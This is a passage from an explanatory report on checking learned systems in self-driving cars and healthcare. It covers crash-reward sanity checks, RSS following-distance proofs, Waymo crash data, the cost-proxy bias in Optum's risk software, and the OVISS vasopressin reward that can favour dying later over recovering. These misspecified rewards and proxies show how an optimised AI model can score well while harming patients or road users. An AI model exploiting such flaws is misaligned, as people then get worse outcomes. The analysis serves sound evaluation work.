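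Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would accept. One of them was for crossing an intersection. The car gained 1 point for reaching the other side, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing in four seconds earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting score the same when

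0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835.

A car that crashes on one crossing in six therefore scores as well as one that stays put. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 110 metres. Under the more cautious of the two rewards, for driving through crowds, a car that crashes once per kilometre scores as well as one that stays put. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

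Ordinary drivers crash far less often than that. Waymo's safety data page, *Safety Impact*, cites a 2022 national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, or about one every 490,000 kilometres. To require this level of safety, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 44 million points instead of 10. Intersections are riskier than the average stretch of road, so a fair penalty would be lower, but still millions of times larger than the actual one.

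Researchers kept crash penalties small because an untrained agent that loses millions of points in every crash soon learns not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, or raising the penalty as the driving improves. Most systems now begin by imitating people, so this is a much weaker reason for a lenient reward.

Engineers can run the same test on a learned reward, because the test needs only the reward's scores for three imagined trips. A reward that fails is clearly wrong, but passing doesn't rule out errors on other trips. Knox and colleagues see no way to check a learned reward fully without already knowing the true one.

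### Deriving a safe following distance

A rule can also limit what the car does regardless of its reward. The first rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017, sets a minimum distance to the car in front. In the 45-metre example, the rear car holds its speed until it responds, but the full rule allows for it accelerating during that time.

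The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B, which is larger than b.

1. While responding, the rear car covers at most vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of at most v + aρ.
2. It then stops within (v + aρ)² / 2b.
3. The front car needs at least w² / 2B to stop.
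4. The gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. If the front car is faster, the gap grows. Once the speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both cars are still.

The rear car therefore avoids a collision if the starting gap is more than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The distance is then 30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres. This result depends heavily on the values chosen, which are only examples because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

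| Change to the assumptions | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 79 m |
| The rear car brakes by at least 6 | 60 m |
| The front car may brake by up to 10 | 114 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 159 m |

Drivers who follow the common two-second rule would leave 60 metres. If a car leaves 103 metres, others will often move into the space. Assuming weaker braking by the front car shortens the gap, but the proof then no longer applies whenever the front car brakes harder than assumed.

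The rule also has to cover cases where the gap becomes too short. The car has ρ seconds to respond, then must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It must not set off again while the gap is unsafe. Each dangerous period therefore starts at the safe distance, from which this response avoids a collision, and ends with a safe gap or a stationary car. The same reasoning applies to the next dangerous period, so the proof holds for a trip of any length.

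Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this argument in *Slow Down, Move Over* using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover. Their proof covers every way of driving that the rule permits, so it applies to any controller that stays within the rule. They also translated controllers into working Python code through steps that preserve the proof.

RSS, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it, is meant to produce a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car could still be in a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. If every driver followed all the rules and the assumptions held, no one would crash.

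### Run-time shields

A run-time shield is software that enforces such a rule while the car drives. It checks each action the learned policy proposes against the measured gap and speeds, and replaces unsafe actions, usually with braking. A policy learned from people might propose closing the gap to 40 metres at motorway speed, but the shield would keep the car at the safe distance, however high the learned reward for tailgating.

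Hard constraints, which restrict the actions a policy can take, are more reliable than adding a penalty to the reward. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that with penalties or limits on average harm, a policy can still break a safety rule, especially early in training or in unfamiliar conditions. Their system builds a safe distance into both the reward and the choice of which networks control the car. It drove more safely and efficiently than rival methods in simulated two-lane traffic.

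The shield also changes which situations the car encounters. Human driving data contains few examples of the long gaps that the shield imposes, or of cars repeatedly cutting in, so a policy trained on it may handle these situations badly. Training the policy with the shield on should help.

These guarantees depend on good measurements. Yan and colleagues took the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, so their results don't cover perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, which engineers can largely check against recordings because what the cameras see depends little on the car's decisions. They aim for one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. Showing this by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles. They argue that redundant sensing systems could reduce this to about 100,000 hours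 of recordings. This works only if the systems seldom fail together, unlike a camera and lidar that both fail in fog.

Planning is harder to check offline because other drivers react to it. A simulator can predict one policy's crash rate almost perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy that confuses people in a way nobody modelled. Learned rewards can fail in the same way, by being accurate for existing policies but wrong for a policy trained on them.

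The following-distance proof assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than B and does not reverse. Strauss and Mitsch derive monitors from the proof that check such assumptions during the drive. A monitor takes two successive measurements and tests whether the model allows the change between them. If the car in front brakes at 9 metres per second squared when the proof assumed at most 8, the test fails and the software can switch to emergency braking. The monitor detects the violation only after it happens, so the car still needs some margin.

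Standards bodies have since begun to state such assumptions openly. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard the car in front might brake. The standard does not set their values, so two cars can both follow it and keep very different distances from the car ahead.

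### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, counting every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
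| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo vehicles had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count this low is uncertain, but it is consistent with a true average of up to about 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85 percent. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, where injuries fell by 48 percent.

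The human figures are less certain than Waymo's because human drivers don't report every crash to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90 percent) than in Phoenix (71 percent) because the human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco, while Waymo's is similar in both cities.

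Peer-reviewed studies, mostly by Waymo researchers, have also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems, reports that the first study, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. A second, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

IIHS, the research institute of the US motor insurers, has checked the figures independently. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the reduction in all crashes was only 35 percent, and in Austin the rate was 4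 percent higher than for people, though the Austin sample was small.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new Waymo cars full of expensive sensors with the average car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles partly answers this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest models, which have modern driver-assistance systems. The difference therefore seems to come from more than newer equipment. Phil Koopman, who criticised Tesla's rolling stops, objects instead that overall averages can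 work as publicity and hide unusual failures.

Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation applies only if there are no deaths and the system never changes. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance, though by chance they would have one or none about a fifth of the time. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

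The record also covers only one company's system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a different system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

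Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its cars meet the "no worse than a baseline" standard for injuries on the streets where they drive. Getting this evidence did not require knowing what objective the cars had learned or proving anything about it.

### Floods and closed lanes

A good average can hide situations that nobody planned for. Waymo's recalls in 2026 included one in November over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, and another over flooded roads.

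The following-distance rule would not have helped with either problem. It does not stop a car from driving into water on a flooded road with no vehicle ahead, and a car can keep the required distance from every other vehicle while driving into a closed lane. An engineer could write a rule for each case, such as "do not enter standing water", but somebody has to think of it first, and the car has to recognise water that may look like wet tarmac. In the terms of Aligned-PAC, the requirement was missing from the pool.

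The crash statistics would not have revealed these problems either. Floods are rare enough to have little effect on an average over 271 million miles, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it contains no evidence about freeways. A recall lets the company correct the specification in every car at once after one has met a situation that nobody wrote down. This works well when the first failure strands a taxi, but it is a poor safeguard if the first failure kills someone.

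### What regulators ask for

Regulators differ in how much evidence they want before a car goes on the road. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. IIHS points out that companies must report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

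Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver's record, which includes drunk, tired and distracted driving, and it is harder to test. Waymo compares its cars in individual conflicts with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

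UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, describes a careful driver in numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared) over 0.6 seconds. If a vehicle cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the car behind, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a collision. An automated car should therefore avoid a crash if the gap is 25 metres, but at 15 metres the model driver would have crashed too. Engineers can test a car against this standard in a simulator or on a track, but only in situations that somebody has modelled.

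Many regulators and companies also use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should cover but does not set a pass mark. Waymo says it uses its safety case to argue that a version of its software is safe enough before releasing it, and uses the crash record afterwards to check its process.

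A safety case can combine a proof about following distance, measurements of sensor errors, test results and a crash record. This suits driving well because each kind of evidence covers some of what the others miss. None of these rules requires a proof that a learned objective matches what people want.

### Better than human or nearly perfect

Regulators still have to decide how safe automated vehicles must be. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, complaining that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

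In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modeled future road deaths to compare releasing autonomous cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they considered, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more.

The result depends on whether the cars improve after release. Suppose a country has 36,000 road deaths a year and automated cars would take over a fifth of the driving, which accounts for 7,200 of them. Releasing cars that are 10 percent safer would save 720 lives a year. Waiting 15 years for cars that are 90 percent safer would save no lives during the wait and 6,480 a year afterwards. If the early cars never improve, waiting saves more lives in total less than two years after the later cars arrive. If the early cars improve steadily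 to 90 percent over the same 15 years, they save about 54,000 lives before the later cars arrive, and waiting never makes up the difference.

The argument for early release is strongest for companies that can learn from their cars on the road and update them all, as robotaxi companies do, and weaker for carmakers that sell a fixed system. A proven limit on the worst collisions would also help, because it would reduce the chance of an early crash that turns the public against the cars.

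Waymo's cars are already well past the choice that Kalra and Groves described, at least in places where they have a long record. Their 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would meet a 75 percent threshold but not a 90 percent one, although Kalra and Groves set their thresholds for deaths. The harder decisions are about places where the cars have no record. Waymo notes that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles provide little evidence of how its cars would handle icy roads. A regulator in a snowy city could allow a small fleet with human drivers on board for the first winter and count injury crashes, which would give a useful answer after a few million miles.

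## Healthcare

Developers of healthcare systems often cannot directly measure the outcome they care about, so they train on something in the records, such as spending or a laboratory value. Doctors' past decisions affect what those records contain. Carmakers, by contrast, can compare their cars with human drivers by counting crashes, because everyone agrees that crashes are bad.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

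Large US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing time and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to score patients and pick the highest scorers. The industry applies software of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product. The health system in the study automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

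The software was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Outsiders rarely see how such a product works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its objective, as well as the inputs, scores and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

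Both findings hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and bias in dealings with doctors. Although the software did not use race as an input, it reproduced the gap because the gap is in the spending it predicts. A proof that its predictions were accurate to the dollar would not have corrected this.

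To measure the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the enrolment line for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers also trained three new predictors that differed only in the label, the outcome the software learns to predict. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each predictor scored highest.

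| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have justified any of these labels, and each of the three predictors was reasonably accurate at predicting the outcomes the other two were trained on. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

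Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The remaining bias may be larger, since patients have to see a doctor for their conditions to be diagnosed and counted.

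The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth, whose Optum business makes the software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, they asked the company to prove the algorithm was not biased or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, as the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported.

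US federal rules now forbid covered healthcare providers from discriminating through decision support tools. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. Checking the inputs for race would have missed this software, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use.

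### When to start vasopressin

Choosing a treatment is harder than predicting an outcome, because the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient got. Septic shock, for example, is dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that tightens blood vessels, and may then add a second drug, vasopressin, but nobody knows exactly when they should add it.

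Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin in septic shock, in a study known as OVISS (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*). They trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy receives measurements such as blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen), and either starts vasopressin or waits.

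The researchers set the reward by hand. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a critical-care website, lists the points:

- −20 if the patient died, applied to the last hour of the record
- +1 for each hour survived
- +1 if lactate fell over the next six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure recovered over the next four hours
- +3 if the patient's organ failure score fell over the next six hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

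In the outside hospitals, the resulting policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose (0.20 against 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and sooner after the shock began (4 hours against 5).

### Points for staying in intensive care

Knox and colleagues checked driving rewards by comparing the scores of a few imagined trips, and the same sanity check works on patients. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20 = 24). A patient who dies after 100 hours earns 80. The study discounted each later hour by 1 percent, which reduces these totals to about 21, 23 and 56, but the patient who dies after 100 hours still scores highest. The record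 ends soon after a patient recovers, so a patient who recovers quickly stops earning points sooner.

The reward may favour vasopressin for another reason. Earlier trials showed that adding vasopressin lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, and the reward gives a point for any reduction. The organ failure score also depends partly on the norepinephrine dose, so a single reduction can add 3 more points, for a total of 4. Five such reductions offset the penalty for a death. A policy trained on this reward could therefore recommend vasopressin widely even if the drug saved nobody, though this doesn't show that the drug saved nobody.

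Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the weights are not empirically calibrated and that small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. They suggest repeating the study with weights that make this impossible. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every component the same weight, the results were no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps.

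Other intensive-care studies have found the same sensitivity. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained 69,120 models to set ventilators, using 1,118 admissions of Covid-19 patients in the Netherlands. They used each model with and without a safety restriction, which lets a policy move the ventilator settings only one step at a time and so keeps it closer to what doctors have done. Of the resulting 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good. When the researchers rescored those with a different balance between short-term signs and final outcomes, 44 percent did poorly.

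Developers can also learn the weights instead of setting them by hand. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer them from the records of 14,012 sepsis patients, after a separate analysis had identified the measurements most closely linked to death. They still had to evaluate the resulting policy using old records.

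### Off-policy evaluation

Hospitals can't try an unproven rule on patients just to see how it scores. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed from records of decisions made under another one. Importance sampling, a standard method, gives each recorded patient a weight:

weight = (chance that the new policy makes the recorded decisions) / (chance that the doctors made them).

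Suppose doctors gave a drug early to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 14 of them survived. Of the other 80, 48 survived. The new policy would give the drug early to 90 percent of patients. The treated patients each get a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the others 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The estimated survival under the new policy is

(14 × 4.5 + 48 × 0.125) / 100 = 69 percent,

compared with 62 percent under the doctors. In effect, the 20 treated patients stand in for 90.

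This method works less well when the new policy departs further from past practice. If doctors had given the drug early to only 2 patients in 100, each would have a weight of 45. With 60 percent survival among the other patients, the estimate would be 96 percent if both survived, 51 percent if one did and 6 percent if neither did. If doctors had never given the drug early, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and no number of such records would solve this data coverage problem.

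Chance can even produce impossible estimates. Suppose doctors treat 2 percent of patients early on average, but treated 3 of these 100 early, and all 3 survived. The estimated survival rate is then 141 percent. Weighted importance sampling, which OVISS used, divides by the sum of the weights (about 145 here) instead of the number of patients, and gives 97 percent. Its estimates always stay within the range of recorded outcomes, but they are biased when there are few records, and the result still depends almost entirely on three patients.

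The estimates vary more when treatment lasts many hours, because each patient's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision. Yu and Huang explain that the variance is highest when the two policies differ a lot and the sequence is long. If doctors agree with a fixed rule 90 percent of the time each hour, only 8 percent of patients are treated according to it for 24 hours, and about 3 in a million for 120 hours. All other patients have a weight of zero from the first decision that departs from the rule.

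OVISS is less extreme, because doctors start vasopressin only once. Even so, of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy advised vasopressin and doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14 percent) got it in the advised hour. Doctors probably agree with the policy most often in clear-cut cases, so The Bottom Line objects that the evaluation is least informative about difficult ones. It also notes that the training method could recommend, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given situation.

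The estimated gain over doctors was 31 reward points per patient, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 52. The interval for the 628 held-out California patients was −48 to 129. The reward was set by hand, so these points are no more meaningful than its weights.

### The missing reason for a decision

Kalimouttou and colleagues also examined deaths directly, recording hour by hour whether each doctor did what the policy recommended and weighting the patients to balance differences in their records. When the doctor agreed with the policy, the odds of death were 0.81 times as high, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.91. About 41 percent of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If the relationship were causal, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that to about 36 percent, or one life saved for every 20 patients.

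All of these weights are correct only if the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. OVISS had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues note that it also lacked data on antibiotics.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival, and half of 10,000 patients get the right antibiotic quickly. Of that half, 28 percent die, compared with 53 percent of the others. Doctors who give antibiotics quickly also tend to give vasopressin quickly, so they follow the policy's advice for 60 percent of their patients, while slower doctors follow it for 40 percent.

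| Group | Quick antibiotic | Slow antibiotic | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | 3,000 | 2,000 | 840 + 1,060 = 1,900 | 38% |
| Doctor did not | 2,000 | 3,000 | 560 + 1,590 = 2,150 | 43% |

The odds ratio is (1,900/3,100) / (2,150/2,850) = 0.81, even though the drug has no effect. A larger dataset would only narrow the interval around 0.81. A Seldonian high-confidence safety test would approve the policy on these records, because its guarantee covers chance errors and assumes that the two groups are otherwise comparable. The insulin experiment avoided this problem because the researchers drew the dose settings for each simulated day at random.

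The E-value, a standard measure, describes how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain a result away. With R as the inverse of the risk ratio,

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For an outcome as common as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so R is 1.11 and E is 1.46, the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. An unmeasured factor that made both following the advice and surviving 1.46 times as likely could account for the whole result. The same formula gives 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the interval nearest to no effect. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly have an effect of that size.

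Adding features of the hospital and the intensive care unit changed the odds ratio in the Pittsburgh data to 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The researchers also tested an outcome that the policy should not affect, death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, and found no relationship. This is reassuring about the statistical method, but the check could not have detected the influence of quick antibiotics, because they would not change whether a patient dies in an odd or even block.

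A more informative check used a rule that starts vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock begins. If early vasopressin were only a sign of an attentive doctor, this rule should have looked good too, but it did not (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). However, doctors may give the drug very early mainly to the sickest patients, which would hide any such effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues list closer monitoring among the possible reasons for the better outcomes, and they want randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. *JAMA* published an erratum to the paper on 6 May 2025, according to UMEM's *Time to Add Vaso?*.

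### The vasopressin trials

A randomised trial is closely related to importance sampling. Researchers assign treatments at random, so they know that each patient had, say, an even chance of either treatment and that the assignment did not depend on antibiotics. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which Murray and colleagues summarise, found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. OVISS implies a relative risk of about 0.88. The comparison is loose because those trials did not test the timing that the policy recommends.

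PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a larger trial of timing, now under way, with 2,050 patients at 13 US hospitals. Each hospital switches monthly between advising doctors to add vasopressin once the dose of other blood-pressure drugs reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and advising them to wait until it reaches 0.4. Doctors can depart from the advice. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The median doses at which the OVISS policy and the doctors in its data started vasopressin both fall between these thresholds.

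ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists the study as active but no longer recruiting. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* gives a completion date of 31 July 2026 and a deadline one year later for reporting results.

The result may not settle the question. If 41 percent of patients die under the higher threshold and 36 percent under the lower one, a trial of this size has about a 64 percent chance of finding a significant difference. This calculation ignores similarities among patients at the same hospital, which reduce the chance further. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals might adopt it instead of a learned policy that weighs many measurements, since a fixed threshold is easier to follow.

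Two smaller studies address related questions. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, in which the electronic records system assigns patients to early or standard timing. The pilot mainly tests whether the system can produce two groups that actually receive vasopressin at different times. Syfrah, a trial listing site, describes a planned 120-patient study of routinely adding vasopressin for patients in the phase of shock when the heart still pumps strongly.

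### Proving that a treatment is no worse

Many medical trials test whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers fix a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points more deaths. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. If 10 percent of patients have complications under both treatments, a trial needs about 3,500 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 14,000 with a 1-point margin.

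*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

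Some tumours would never have harmed anyone, so detecting more cancers is not quite the goal. The trial therefore also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which are more likely to be dangerous ones that the screening missed. These were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That is still a useful result for a non-inferiority trial. Suppose 2 in 1,000 women in the standard group had such a cancer. That group would have about 106 cases and the AI group 93, with a 95 percent interval from about 33 percent fewer to 16 percent more. Such a trial can rule out an increase of more than about a sixth, but it can't show that AI prevents these cancers. Showing that AI is no worse is enough here because using AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent in interim results, according to ecancer (January 2026).

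Non-inferiority testing can let performance decline over successive products. If each new product is compared only with the last, and each may be up to 2 points worse, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the original treatment even though every product passed its trial. Comparing each one with the best treatment available prevents this.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Trials on this scale are too slow and expensive to run for every use of AI. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

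Most of the safety comes from the short list of drugs the AI can prescribe. The list excludes pills, so the AI cannot prescribe oral isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, whatever objective it has learned. The list is a hard limit on the AI's actions, like a car's run-time shield, and people can check it by reading it.

The review stages provide weaker evidence. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3 percent (3 divided by the number of cases). After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the limit is 0.6 percent. That may be enough evidence for a skin cream, because a patient who gets a rash can stop using it, but it would be far too little for a drug that could kill. Reviewers also compare the AI's choice with their own, so they would miss any mistake that doctors share.

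Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Renewals are less risky in one respect, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has taken it before.

### Software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of the medical devices it reviews through a route called 510(k). The maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which is a form of the "no worse than a baseline" standard. The maker normally has to apply again after a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for learned software because developers can retrain it every month.

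Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The agency's guidance on these predetermined change control plans, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making the change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and how the update will reach users.
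3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the protocol controls them.

The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application. Changes outside the plan still need a new review, and the device has to keep its intended use.

Like a learning guarantee, a plan of this kind covers a procedure for producing new versions, but it relies on testing each version and provides no assurance about untested ones. Each version also needs fresh test data, just as each attempt at the pass-all test needs new requirements.

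The plan does not require proof that the software's objective matches what doctors or patients want, so the pass marks determine whether a mismatch is caught. If the pass mark were accuracy at predicting cost, every update of the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have passed. A pass mark that compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score would have caught the fault in the first version.

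### Narrow dosing windows

For most treatments, a hospital can reasonably ask whether a program is no worse than its doctors, but for some drugs the program has to come close to the best possible dose because too much and too little are both harmful. Doctors treating bipolar disorder with lithium often aim for a blood level between 0.6 and 1.0 millimoles per litre. Lower levels may not prevent relapse, and levels above about 1.5 are often toxic. The level rises in proportion to the dose, so if the best dose for a patient gives a level of 0.8, a dose more than 25 percent too high or too low puts the level outside the target range.

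Drug regulators usually accept a generic drug if the amount that reaches the blood is shown to be between 80 and 125 percent of the original's. European regulators tighten this range to between 90 and 111 percent for drugs with a narrow therapeutic window.

It is also unusually easy to check how close a lithium dose is to the best one, because a blood test shows within days whether the level is right. A developer can limit the size of each dose change, require a blood test after each one and hand the case to a doctor if the level leaves the range. Septic shock has no equivalent test. Nobody can measure how much better a patient would have done if vasopressin had started three hours earlier, so a hospital has to compare groups of patients. With 41 percent of them dying, matching current care would be a poor result.

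## Finance

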